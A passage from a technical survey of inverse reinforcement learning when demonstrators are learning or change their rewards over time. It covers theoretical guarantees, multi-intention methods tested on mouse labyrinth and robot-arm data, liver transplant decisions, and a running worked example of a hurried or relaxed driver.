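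They also built an environment with four reward functions that all lead an experienced demonstrator to the same policy. The reward functions differ by adding the same amount c(s) to the value of every action in environment state s, an adjustment that Shehab and colleagues' method can make freely. After any number of trajectories from the experienced demonstrator, the observer would still give each reward function a probability of 25%. When the demonstrator was a direct-evaluation learner and β = 5, the probability of the true reward function approached 1 within 500 trajectories.

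This works because a beginner's estimates change only for the actions they have tried, so c(s) raises or lowers those estimates relative to the ones for untried actions, which are still at zero. But the observer must know that the estimates started at zero. If they had started at c(s), the amount would again be the same for every action and the ambiguity would return. Nobody knows a real beginner's starting estimates, so part of the learner's advantage in this experiment comes from information that the experimenters supplied.

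In more ordinary environments the results were mixed. On a 5 × 5 grid with 25 candidate rewards, a Q-learner could be more informative than an experienced demonstrator at β = 2, but the experienced demonstrator was more informative at β = 10. In randomly generated environments with three to six states, each of the Q-learner's trajectories provided less information than one from the experienced demonstrator, but 200 of them together provided more. In most cases the Q-learner had provided more within the first 30. Giles and Chan's explanation is that an experienced demonstrator repeatedly shows what the best trajectory looks like, while a learner shows how much they liked each of the different trajectories they tried.

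The advantage disappears if the observer uses the wrong model. In Giles and Chan's grid experiment, the observer treated a Q-learner as an experienced demonstrator with a fixed policy. After 181 trajectories, it gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%. Treating an experienced demonstrator as a learner was about as bad. The Q-learner's early trajectories misled the observer most, which supports letting people practise before recording them, as is common.

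Mistakes about the details of learning mattered less. When the learner's λ was 0.5, the observer could assume any value from 0 to 0.8 and still assign the true reward a probability of at least 20%. These experiments used exact calculations over a short list of rewards, and the observer always knew β. Giles and Chan did not test real people, and say it remains open whether their models describe human learning well.

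### Working backwards from an improvement

Someone watching a beginner practise an unfamiliar board game can often work out the aim from which moves the beginner gives up. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that the learner evaluates each action as if they would follow their old policy π₁ afterwards, and then makes Boltzmann choices based on those values. Jacq and colleagues call the step from π₁ to the new policy π₂ a soft policy improvement. They prove that an observer who knows both policies, the transition function, γ and β can recover the reward as

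r(s, a) = (1/β) × [log π₂(a | s) + γ × the expected value of KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) at s′]

The recovered reward can differ from the true one by the same kind of adjustment as before, which doesn't affect the best policy. The KL term is the divergence between the old and new policies at the next environment state. It corrects for the learner having evaluated the future using the old policy.

The observer can outperform the learner. On a small grid, Jacq and colleagues recorded a learner that scored −19.7 moving at random and 0.72 after one improvement. An agent trained on the reward recovered from this behavior scored 5.68, the highest score possible.

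When the observer saw only samples of behaviour, the results depended on how the learner actually learned. The method still assumed soft policy improvements and used the wrong value of β.

| How the learner improved | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration, a related method | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
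| Random steps towards the best policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

Jacq and colleagues conclude that the observer equals or outperforms every learner. When the learner used Q-learning, the observer's average score was lower than the learner's, but the difference was within the variation between runs. On three of four simulated robot tasks, the observer clearly beat the learner's last recorded policy. On the fourth, a hopping robot, it did worse than the learner's first policy.

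A single change of behaviour is also weak evidence of learning, because the formula can find a reward that makes almost any change look like an improvement. For any two policies that give every action some probability, it returns a reward under which the later policy is a soft improvement on the earlier one. Substituting the formula into the equation for the values confirms this. If a driver switches from the hurried policy to the relaxed one, the formula returns the relaxed driver's reward, up to a constant, so the switch looks as if the driver had always wanted scenery and had just discovered a scenic road.

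A third policy can test this explanation. If the driver goes back to the motorway, the second change implies the hurried driver's reward, which contradicts the reward implied by the first change, so the driver can't be making soft improvements towards one fixed reward.

Later methods assume a different kind of learner, who improves by small steps in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the numbers that define the learner's policy at every step. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses only trajectories, but assumes the observer knows the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. An engineer may know a program's learning rate but would have to guess a person's.

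### Liver transplants over 25 years

Doctors have to act while their knowledge of what works is still developing. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) tried to infer from decisions alone how that knowledge developed. They used American records of patients who registered for a liver transplant between 1995 and 2020. Each decision was about which waiting patient should receive an available liver. They described each possible match by eight features, including age, blood-type mismatch and several laboratory measurements.

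In their model, the decision-maker has a belief about how much each feature contributes to a good outcome (its weight). For each decision, they draw one set of weights at random from this belief and use it to choose. One version of the method assumes that the decision-maker updates the belief by Bayes' rule after each outcome, and estimates both the changing beliefs and the true weights. The other version assumes only that beliefs usually change a little at a time. The researchers used this more flexible version on the real records.

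Two of the laboratory measurements, creatinine and INR (a measure of blood clotting), mattered least in 2000 but gained importance over the following years. This matches the 2002 introduction of MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease that gives both measurements heavy weight. Their importance fell towards the end of the decade, as more patients received priority for conditions that the score doesn't cover. It rose again after 2015, when a new rule limited such exceptions. The method had no information about these events.

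The match suggests that the method detects real changes in practice, but it doesn't show that doctors' beliefs caused them. A doctor who follows a new official score may choose different patients without changing their mind about which transplants work best. The flexible version also doesn't estimate a true reward, so it would describe a change of priorities in the same way as a change of knowledge. Hüyük and colleagues claim to identify only how a person is effectively behaving, not their real intentions.

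They also tested the methods on seven simulated decision-makers, six of whom changed over time. Each error below is the sum of the absolute errors in the eight weights, averaged over the decisions.

| Method | Range of errors for the seven decision-makers |
|---|---|
| One fixed reward for all the data | 0.15–0.26 |
| A separate reward for each of five periods | 0.29–0.37 |
| A separate reward for each of ten periods | 0.39–0.42 |
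| Beliefs that usually change a little at a time | 0.13–0.20 |

For every decision-maker, pooling all the data gave a lower average error than dividing it into periods, although there were only five runs and some estimates varied a lot between them. Each period has less data, and fitting the periods separately ignores how similar neighbouring ones are. So an observer who splits the record because they suspect someone is learning may make the estimates worse.

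A method called T-REX, which learns from ranked examples, was used with later decisions ranked above earlier ones, on the assumption that they had better results. It did much worse than giving all eight features equal weight, with errors above 1.4 in estimating the true weights, compared with 0.48. The assumption can fail because patients who arrive later may be sicker, so results can get worse even as decisions improve.

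### What an observer can guarantee

Simulations don't establish whether an observer can reliably find a learner's true reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this question mathematically. A learner takes T actions and sees the reward for each. The observer sees only the actions and produces a new estimate R_t of the true reward R* at every step. A useful guarantee is that the observer's total error grows more slowly than T, so the average error per step approaches zero as T increases.

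They use two models of the learner. A no-regret learner's total loss from not always taking the best action is at most f(T), where f(T) grows more slowly than T:

T × R*(best action) − Σₜ R*(aₜ) ≤ f(T)

For example, the hurried driver's rewards can be scaled to 1 for the motorway, 0.75 for the ordinary road and 0 for the scenic road. A newcomer who takes the scenic road five times, the ordinary road ten times and then always the motorway has a total loss of 5 × 1 + 10 × 0.25 = 7.5. After 1,000 trips, the average loss is 0.0075 per trip.

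A Boltzmann learner makes Boltzmann choices based on an estimate R̂_t that approaches the true reward:

Σₜ (largest error of R̂_t for any action) ≤ f(T)

where f(T) grows no faster than some power of T below 1. This learner keeps making random mistakes even after learning everything. With β = 1, the hurried driver loses 0.08 per trip on the same scale forever, so a Boltzmann learner with a fixed β is usually not a no-regret learner.

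Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the observer's error in several ways. The most lenient is the best-response distance, the true reward lost by always taking the action that R_t ranks highest. A stricter measure is the KL divergence between the Boltzmann choices implied by R_t and those implied by R*. The strictest compares the rewards themselves, for instance by taking the largest error across all actions. The results below apply to a person who faces the same choice every time.

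| Measure of the observer's error | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | At most 1 + f(T) | Conjectured guarantee |
| KL divergence | No method can guarantee slower growth than T | Conjectured guarantee |
| Largest error in the reward | No method can guarantee slower growth than T | Proven guarantee for averaging |

The guarantee of 1 + f(T) comes from copying the learner. At each step, the observer assigns a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to every other action. An observer who acts on this estimate repeats the learner's last action, so the observer's loss at each step equals the learner's loss one step earlier. At the first step, the observer has no action to copy, so it guesses and loses at most 1. For the newcomer above, an observer who first guesses the scenic road loses 1 + 7.5 = 8.5 in total. When there are several environment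 states, the observer copies the learner's last action in each, and the bound becomes the number of environment states plus f(T).

Copying identifies the best road but doesn't show how the other two compare. Once the newcomer has settled on the motorway, the estimated rewards are 1 for the motorway and 0 for both other roads, so the ordinary road looks as bad as the scenic road. If the motorway closes, the estimate gives no reason to prefer either.

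When the demonstrator is a no-regret learner, no method can guarantee a total error that grows more slowly than the number of trips, T. Suppose the driver takes the motorway on every trip. This behaviour has no regret if the motorway is worth 1 and the other two roads 0, and also if all three roads are worth ⅓. The observer sees the same record in both cases, so it has to make the same estimates. The two reward vectors are 0.82 apart, so for at least one of them the error averages at least 0.41 per trip, and the total grows in proportion to T.

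### Averaging over a Boltzmann learner

A Boltzmann learner keeps trying every option, so the observer can compare them all. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse a simple strategy for doing so. Let p_t(a) be the share of the learner's past choices that were action a. The observer picks the reward whose Boltzmann choices match these shares:

R_t(a) = (1/β) × log p_t(a) + a constant

The constant fixes the sum of the rewards. For a single repeated choice, this is the mixed reward from earlier sections, with one free number for each option. The guarantee therefore applies to pooled demonstrations.

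Two things separate R_t from the true reward. The shares vary by chance, and they include choices from when the learner's estimates were worse. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error at step t is below

(1/κ) × [(2/β) × √(2 log(2n(T − 1)/δ) / (t − 1)) + f(t − 1)/(t − 1)]

where n is the number of options and κ is the smallest probability of any option, either in the record so far or under the true reward. The square root covers chance, and f(t − 1)/(t − 1) is the average of the learner's own past errors. If f(T) is √T, both shrink at about the rate of 1/√t. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar result for several environment states, giving less weight to those that the learner rarely visits.

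The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. The hurried driver takes the scenic road with probability 0.013, so 1/κ is at least 76. With f(T) = √T and δ = 0.05, the bound on the error is about 26 after 1,000 trips, although the rewards only range from 0 to 4. The bound falls to 1 after about a million trips. The actual error is probably much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The theorem is consistent with Giles and Chan's poor results after 181 trajectories because it concerns the long run.

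The conjectures are about removing this dependence on rare options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect that some method keeps the total KL divergence below a multiple of β√(nT), but they haven't found one. The averaging result already implies a weaker guarantee for the best-response distance, because acting on reward estimates that are off by at most e loses at most 2e. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know every option's value exactly, which is unrealistic for people with limited abilities.

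### When pooling does no lasting harm

Averaging works for the Boltzmann learner because its total deviation from one true reward grows more slowly than time, whereas the total deviation of a driver who keeps switching between two rewards grows in proportion to time.

Suppose a newcomer with the hurried driver's rewards chooses roads at random for the first 20 trips and then knows their true values. If we shift the rewards to average zero, as the newcomer's initial estimates do, the largest error on each early trip is 2.33. The total deviation reaches about 47 and then stops growing. Now suppose a driver is hurried on half of all trips and relaxed on the other half. This driver's two rewards for the motorway are 4 and 0, so any single reward must deviate from them by at least 2 per trip on average. The total deviation is therefore at least 2T, and f(t − 1)/(t − 1) never falls below 2.

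The table shows the gaps in the mixed reward between roads if the pooled shares equal their expected values. The newcomer's true gaps are 1 and 4.

| Trips in the pool | Newcomer: motorway over ordinary | Newcomer: motorway over scenic | Two moods: motorway over ordinary | Two moods: motorway over scenic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 | 2.12 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 3.59 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 3.95 | 0.33 | 0 |

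More data corrects the error caused by the newcomer's early mistakes but makes no difference for the driver with two moods. The estimated gap to the scenic road recovers slowly because an informed newcomer would rarely take that road, so even a few early trips inflate its share of trips.

Pooling is harmless in the long run if the reward the person acts on settles, whether it was changing because they were learning or because their wants changed. A driver who loves scenery for 20 trips and is then in a hurry for the rest of their life meets the condition without learning, because the total deviation from the hurried reward also stops growing and the mixed reward approaches that reward. A learner can fail the condition if roadworks keep changing which road is fastest and their estimates never catch up.

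Rare switches also cause lasting errors if they continue at a constant rate. If a driver makes one trip a day and relaxes every Sunday, the driver's reward deviates from the hurried reward by 4 on one trip in seven, an average of 0.57 per trip. No matter how long the recording is, the mixed reward puts the motorway only 1.69 above the scenic road, while the driver values the motorway 4 higher from Monday to Saturday and 4 lower on Sunday.

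## Can the separate rewards be recovered?

The driver who relaxes every Sunday has two stable rewards, and a single reward fitted to the pooled data won't be close to both, however much data there is. An alternative is to fit two rewards and infer which one applied to each trip. Several methods do this, and they differ mainly in how they assume the reward changes. If that assumption is wrong, a method can predict behaviour well and still recover the wrong rewards.

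### One reward for each demonstration

The simplest assumption is that the reward stays the same throughout a demonstration but may differ between demonstrations. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babes-Vroman et al., 2011) introduced a method for this case that combines IRL with expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure for fitting a model when some of the data are missing. Here, the missing data are which reward the demonstrator had in each demonstration. The user chooses the number of rewards and a starting guess for each, and the algorithm alternates between two steps.

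The assignment step computes the probability that demonstration i came from mood k:

q_ik = α_k P(ζ_i | w_k) / Σ_j α_j P(ζ_i | w_j)

The fitting step divides each demonstration between the moods in these proportions. The new share α_k is the average of q_ik over all demonstrations. The new weights w_k best fit the demonstrations when demonstration i counts in proportion to q_ik. In maximum-entropy IRL, this means matching the demonstrations' average features weighted by q_ik, instead of their unweighted average.

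Suppose the observer of our driver already has the right weights, (4, 0) and (0, 4), and equal shares for the two moods. The hurried driver takes the motorway with probability 0.721 and the relaxed driver with probability 0.013, so a motorway trip is about 55 times as likely when the driver is hurried. The assignment step therefore gives 98% of that trip to the hurried group. A trip on the ordinary road has probability 0.265 in both moods, so it doesn't help distinguish them, and each group gets half of it.

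In practice the observer starts from a guess about the rewards, say (1, 0) and (0, 1). Under this guess, the hurried driver values the motorway 1 unit more than the scenic road, when the true gap is 4. The table shows how the estimated gap changes with unlimited data in two cases. In one, the observer has unlinked single trips. In the other, the trips come in sittings of three, and the observer knows that the driver's mood stayed the same within each sitting.

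| Updates | Gap learned from single trips | Gap learned from sittings of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 3.44 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 3.93 |

With single trips, the algorithm never narrows the gap it started with. It settles on weights of about (0.09, −0.91) and (−0.91, 0.09), which reproduce the pooled record as well as the true weights do. The record of single trips has three proportions that sum to 1, so only two of them are independent. The observer is trying to estimate five numbers: two weights for each mood and the share of hurried trips. Collecting more trips makes the two independent proportions more precise but doesn't add a third.

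Sittings add information because they show which choices go together. Let p be the probability of the motorway in one mood and q in the other, and let α be the share of the first mood. The pooled proportion is αp + (1 − α)q. If the trips in a sitting were unrelated, two of them would both be on the motorway in 13.5% of cases, but the driver does this in 26.0%. The excess equals

α(1 − α)(p − q)²

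This is one equation with two unknowns, α and p − q. Three trips from a sitting give another. If we subtract the pooled motorway proportion from each trip's result (1 for the motorway, 0 otherwise) and multiply the three differences, their average is

α(1 − α)(1 − 2α)(p − q)³

For our driver this average is zero, so α is one half. The excess of 12.5 percentage points then gives p − q = 0.708, and adding half of that to the pooled proportion of 0.367 gives p = 0.721, the hurried driver's true probability. The same calculation works for the other roads. We cannot tell from it which group is the hurried one, since swapping the two names changes nothing. It also assumes that the trips in a sitting are related only through the driver's mood, so a habit of repeating the last road would make the estimates wrong.

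A long route through a city can also serve as a session of many decisions, because the driver chooses at every junction. Ashwood and colleagues point out that one decision may reveal nothing about which reward is active, but several greatly reduce the uncertainty.

Even with linked choices, EM can fail if its starting guesses are poor. If the two guesses are identical, every trip is equally likely under both, so both groups receive the same average features and learn the mixed reward. Users therefore run EM from several random starting guesses and keep the best result.

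Choi and Kim's 2012 method also assumes one reward per demonstration, but it doesn't fix the number of rewards in advance. It uses a Dirichlet process, a probability model in which new groups can appear as data arrive. Before accounting for the driver's actions, the model gives a new demonstration probability n_k/(n + c) of joining an existing group of n_k demonstrations and probability c/(n + c) of starting a new group, where n is the number of demonstrations seen so far. With c = 1 and ten earlier trips, nine hurried and one relaxed, these probabilities are 82% for the hurried group, 9% for the relaxed group and 9% for a new group. The user no longer chooses the number of groups but still has to choose c, or a distribution for it, and a larger c makes new groups more likely.

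### Switches within a demonstration

A driver's reward can also change partway through a trip. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, Nguyen, Low and Jaillet give the example of a driver who is taking the highway to lunch and changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect. Their model has a fixed number of reward functions, and the probability of switching from one to another can vary by location. If the data include features that influence switching, such as whether the toll is on, the model can also predict switches in places the driver has never been.

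The algorithm is again EM, but the assignment step now uses the order of the choices. Suppose our driver's mood changes between choices with probability 10%, and the driver takes the motorway, then the ordinary road, then the motorway again. The choice of the ordinary road alone gives no information about the mood. The motorway trip before it raises the probability that the driver was in a hurry on the ordinary road to 89%, and the one after it raises this to 98%. A forward pass through the record collects evidence from earlier choices, and a backward pass collects it from later ones.

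After EM finishes, Nguyen and colleagues use the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable sequence of hidden states, to divide each trajectory into segments with one reward each. The user supplies the number of rewards and normally the environment's transition function, though Nguyen and colleagues note that it can also be estimated from the record.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler model of switching, in which the probability of moving to another reward depends only on the current reward. The inner step of its method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, finds each reward without requiring it to be a weighted sum of features. One version needs the transition function, and another learns without it.

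Their rule for switching does not account for fatigue or thirst that builds up over time. A mouse that has just drunk is less likely to keep looking for water, and its position shows whether it has been at the water port. SWIRL, the method Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, therefore lets the probability of switching depend on the animal's location. The reward can depend on the last few locations as well as the current one, so SWIRL can represent a mouse that values arriving at the water port but not staying there.

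The number of states grows quickly as this memory gets longer. A labyrinth with 127 locations has 127² = 16,129 pairs of current and previous location, and adding a third location would bring the number to about two million. Sheng and colleagues replace the fixed window with a recurrent neural network, which reads the record one step at a time and keeps a running summary. At each step, their method, PRISM, multiplies the network's probability for each reward by the probability of the observed action under that reward, then rescales the products to sum to 1. The network learns how much of the past matters, but the user still chooses the number of rewards and supplies or estimates the transition function. The assignment step also has no backward pass, so in the example of the three trips, a network that had learned the switching probability would stop at 89% for the middle trip.

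### Gradual changes

Ashwood and colleagues assume that the reward drifts instead of switching. Their method, dynamic IRL, describes it as a changing mixture of a few fixed maps, each of which gives every location a reward:

r_t(s) = g_1,t u₁(s) + g_2,t u₂(s) + … + g_K,t u_K(s)

The u's are the maps and the g's are their strengths at time t. Each strength follows a random walk, so it equals its previous value plus a small random change. The smaller the size of these changes, σ, the smoother the drift. The algorithm alternates between improving the maps and improving the strengths, holding the other fixed each time.

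For 127 locations and 20 time steps, a separate reward for every location and time would require 2,540 numbers, while two maps and their strengths at each time step require 294. In a simulation with 200 trajectories of 50 steps on a small grid, the method closely recovered both maps and the changes in their strengths, after the researchers had adjusted for constants and scales that cannot be determined from behaviour.

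However, the model uses the same drift schedule for every demonstration, so if one mouse tires after five seconds and another after fifteen, it fits a single curve to both. Ashwood and colleagues therefore used a clustering algorithm to select similar trajectories before fitting. They report that the method needs more than a hundred such trajectories.

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with dynamic IRL on a simulated agent that switched abruptly between heading for a goal and giving up. They varied σ from 0.01 to 10 to see whether a less smooth random walk could imitate the switches, but changing σ made little difference. Their method predicted the agent's actions better, and they conclude that animals' intentions probably also change in steps. However, it also predicted better when both methods had only one reward, so part of its advantage comes from how it fits a reward rather than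 how it models switching. Dynamic IRL with σ = 0.1 also had a lower error for the first goal (2.97 against 5.58), although it did badly on the second.

Whether to model a changing reward as steps or drift may depend on the case. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, built a framework that allows both. They inferred that mice catching crickets switched between a small set of objectives, while the rewards of mice learning a labyrinth changed gradually.

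Most of these methods also need a small set of possible locations and actions. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes continuous movement as a changing combination of motifs and obtains the reward weights by subtracting the discounted future value. That value is practical to compute only in discrete settings, so the researchers checked the recovered rewards only in those settings.

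| Method | How the reward may change | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Babes-Vroman and colleagues | Between demonstrations | Number of rewards |
| Choi and Kim | Between demonstrations | A prior on how readily new rewards appear |
| Nguyen and colleagues | In steps, with probabilities that can depend on the place | Number of rewards, transition function |
| Ashwood and colleagues | Gradually, on one schedule for all demonstrations | Number of maps, smoothness, transition function, similar demonstrations |
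| Zhu and colleagues | In steps, depending only on the current reward | Number of rewards, and the transition function in one version |
| Ke and colleagues | In steps, depending on the current reward and place | Number of rewards, length of memory, transition function |
| Sheng and colleagues | In steps, depending on the record so far | Number of rewards, known or estimated transition function |

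### Mice in a labyrinth

Researchers have tested most of the methods that let the reward change within a demonstration on the labyrinth recordings that Ashwood and colleagues used. These recordings cover ten thirsty mice for seven hours, and researchers have sampled them differently. Zhu and colleagues took the 200 trajectories that Ashwood and colleagues had selected, each about 20 steps long, and settled on two rewards, which they named "thirsty" and "tired". Ke and colleagues cut the raw recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps, which include wandering and repeated trips. They found that three rewards fitted best. One was high at the water port, another at the entrance (the mouse's home), and the third encouraged exploring.

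Sheng and colleagues used the same 238 trajectories and also chose three rewards. On trajectories not used in training, they report an average log probability per step of −0.65 for PRISM and −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are natural logarithms, PRISM assigned the mouse's actual move about 8% more probability per step, on a geometric average.

This comparison may be unfair to SWIRL. The input to PRISM's network includes the mouse's current action, which is the same action the model is scored on predicting. Sheng and colleagues don't give a formula for their test score. If the score uses the network's output to weight the rewards, the network can give more weight to the reward that fits the action already in its input.

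The road example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the driver's mood is random on every trip, so the earlier record doesn't help to predict the next road. The best possible average log probability is then −1.09, while an observer who knew the mood would score −0.64. A network that sees the road first can pick "hurried" for every motorway trip and "relaxed" for every scenic one. It scores −0.59, better than the observer who knows the mood, without predicting anything. The values it would give the three roads add up to 1.71, so they can't be probabilities of the next choice.

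Zhu and colleagues' scores have a smaller problem of the same kind. They ran their algorithm from ten random starting guesses and kept the run that scored best on the test trajectories. Selecting a run by its test score tends to make the reported score too good.

### How many rewards are there?

Most of the methods must be given the number of rewards in advance, and prediction scores don't always show what it should be. Sheng and colleagues tried one to six rewards on the mouse data and on BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. For the robot data, they used a pretrained image model to group the camera images into 2,048 environment states, and grouped the arm's movements into 32 actions.

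| Number of rewards | Test score, mice | Test score, robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

Both scores keep improving with more rewards. For the mice, Sheng and colleagues chose three rewards because the gains shrink beyond three and because three match water, home and exploring. For the robot, they chose four because with five or more the segments became too short to name. The four rewards divided the recordings into phases that they call approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. The boundaries were sharp and fell in similar places for different objects and settings, although the method had no phase labels.

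The person controlling the arm may have wanted the same thing throughout, such as a cup on a shelf. A single reward for that result could lead them to approach, grasp and carry the cup, provided the environment state recorded whether the gripper was holding it. The four recovered rewards therefore usefully describe how people do the task, but they are weak evidence that people wanted four different things within a few seconds.

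Zhu and colleagues argue that choosing the number of rewards by hand is an advantage, because a researcher can decide how finely to divide an animal's intentions. This is reasonable when the aim is to describe behaviour, but less helpful for finding out how many rewards a person has.

### Better prediction and the right rewards

Adding a second or third reward nearly always improves the prediction of behaviour, but this does not prove that the recovered rewards are the animal's own. Researchers can check that directly only in simulations, where they know the true rewards.

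Ke and colleagues ran such a test with a simulated agent that alternated between seeking water and going home, and that got water only once per visit. They fitted four versions of their model, which differed in whether location affected switching and whether the reward included memory. All four predicted the agent's behaviour better than a single fixed reward did, but only the version with both features recovered the true rewards accurately. A researcher who tried only one of the other three would have seen a clear improvement over the standard method and might have trusted rewards that were wrong.

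With real animals, there are several other ways to get good predictions from the wrong rewards. Zhu and colleagues studied nine thirsty mice that could lick either of two spouts, only one of which gave water. The rewarded spout changed from time to time. They recovered three "intentions":

- In "exploitation", the mice stayed with a spout that had worked and left one that had failed, and they chose correctly on 86% of trials.
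- In "disengaged" periods, they stayed after a success but chose at random after a failure, and were right 64% of the time.
- In "exploration", they tended to switch spouts whatever had happened, and were right 56% of the time.

A mouse that wanted water all along could have produced all of these patterns. The fitted rewards describe three strategies, and a mouse may change strategy because it has lost track of which spout works or has stopped paying attention. Each recovered reward is ambiguous in the same way as a single reward, because the behaviour could reflect either what the demonstrator wants or how it judges its situation.

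All the methods that switch between rewards also assume that demonstrators don't anticipate their own changes, because they compute a separate policy for each reward as if it would last forever. Beth, the walker who takes a detour because she expects to give in near the doughnut shop, violates this assumption. Such a method has to attribute her detour to a preference for the longer street or to a third reward. People who plan around being tired by evening would cause similar errors.

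Comparing groups of animals can provide evidence from outside the model, if the groups differ only in the motivation being tested. Ashwood and colleagues also fitted their model to ten mice that were not thirsty, and found a reward for home and one for exploring, but none for water. This is not good evidence that the method detects thirst, because these mice also had no water port, which could explain the result equally well. Testing mice that weren't thirsty in a labyrinth with a working port would separate the two explanations.

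Brain recordings are another outside check. Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to data from mice moving around an empty arena while researchers measured their dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward and learning. The model recovered five rewards for moving from one kind of behaviour to another, such as from sniffing to running. Their correlations with the average dopamine signal in the corresponding periods were 0.48, 0.40, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.04. The model did not use the dopamine data, so the two highest correlations support the view that those rewards reflect something real in the animal. However, the highest accounts for only about 23% of the variation in that signal.

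Jha and colleagues had their fitted models generate long stretches of behaviour and found that these reproduced key features of the real animals' performance. This is a more demanding test than predicting the next action, because small errors can build up over a long run. But it still can't distinguish between two sets of rewards that imply the same policies.

### Changes over months

When the reward changes once and stays changed, the observer can look for the date of the change by trying every possible date, fitting one reward to the trips before it and another to the trips after it, and keeping the date with the highest total likelihood. Likmeta and colleagues (2021) studied non-stationary experts in real-life problems and, according to Zhu and colleagues, also kept the reward fixed within each episode.

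The observer can date a large change more precisely than a small one. Suppose our driver's weights change permanently from (4, 0) to (0, 4). Each trip on the wrong side of the proposed date lowers the log-likelihood by 2.83 on average, so a date that is two trips off is almost 300 times less likely than the true one. If the weights instead change from (1.2, 0.8) to (0.8, 1.2), each misplaced trip lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.044 on average, so it takes about 65 trips to provide as much evidence as one trip does for the large change. However, small changes do the least harm to a pooled estimate.

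If the reward drifts without any clear break, the observer can update the weights after every trip by a constant fraction of the latest error:

new w = old w + η × (features of the latest trip − features the model expected)

This is the maximum-entropy gradient for one trip at a time. The step size η determines how quickly older trips lose influence. For example, the same kind of update can estimate a simpler quantity, the proportion of trips on the motorway. After a lasting change of mood, this estimate gets halfway to the new proportion in 7 trips if η is 0.1, and in 69 if η is 0.01. But while the hurried driver's mood stays constant, random choices shift the estimate by about 10 percentage points either way with the larger η and about 3 with the smaller.

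The best step size η balances this noise against the delay. If the true proportion drifts by δ per trip, the estimate trails it by about δ/η. For a drift of 0.1 percentage points per trip, the total squared error is smallest when η is about 0.027. The estimate then trails by 3.7 points and has a random error of about 5.2 points. An observer who doesn't know how fast the proportion drifts has to guess η or choose it by testing predictions.

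If η shrinks as 1/t instead, where t is the number of trips so far, the estimate is the average over all trips. It becomes less noisy but falls increasingly far behind a steady drift.

A constant step also does little to help the observer model the driver who relaxes every Sunday. With η = 0.1, a trip on the scenic road lowers the estimated motorway proportion by a tenth of its value, and the following weekdays bring it back up. The observer needs two rewards to describe this driver, and a way to tell which one applies.

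### Asking the driver again

A machine that acts for a person can often get this information by asking. Suppose a navigation app recommends the motorway when its latest information is that the driver is in a hurry, and the scenic road otherwise. The driver starts in a hurry and, before each trip, has a 1% chance of switching between being in a hurry and not. An app that learns the driver's preference only at the start will recommend the wrong road on about 475 of the next 1,000 trips. After the first few hundred trips it is wrong about half the time, so its total number of errors grows roughly in proportion to the number of trips.

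Now suppose the app asks after each trip which of the two roads would have been better, and follows the latest answer. If the answers are always right, the app makes one mistake each time the driver's mood changes, or about 10 in 1,000 trips. The number of mistakes depends on how often the mood changes, not on how long the driver uses the app.

Real answers contain mistakes too. If the driver answers by Boltzmann choice with β = 1, then 1.8% of the answers name the wrong road, and an app that follows every answer makes about 28 mistakes. An app that waits for two matching answers before changing its recommendation takes two trips to notice each change of mood, but it ignores most of the wrong answers and makes about 21 mistakes in total. Choosing η involves the same trade-off between delay and noise.

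This calculation assumes that the driver can judge the trip after taking it and that neither the trip nor the question changes the driver's mood. If the scenic road relaxes a hurried driver, they answer on arrival in a relaxed mood, and the app counts its mistake as a success. Asking before departure avoids this problem but interrupts the driver more when they have the least time.

Asking the driver "are you in a hurry?" also supplies the label missing from the pooled record. With labels, the observer can fit each reward separately, without linked trips, a model of switching or a guess at how the mood evolves. The observer still has to choose the categories, and a driver who is tired as well as hurried may not fit either answer. Labels also can't put the recovered rewards on a common scale.

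Even labelled data can be too scarce. The hurried driver takes the scenic road on only 1.3% of trips, so 1,000 labelled hurried trips contain about 13 scenic ones. From these, the observer can estimate how much more the hurried driver values the motorway than the scenic road with a standard error of about 0.28, where the true difference is 4. A sample of 100 trips would typically include only one or two scenic ones, and about a quarter of such samples would include none.
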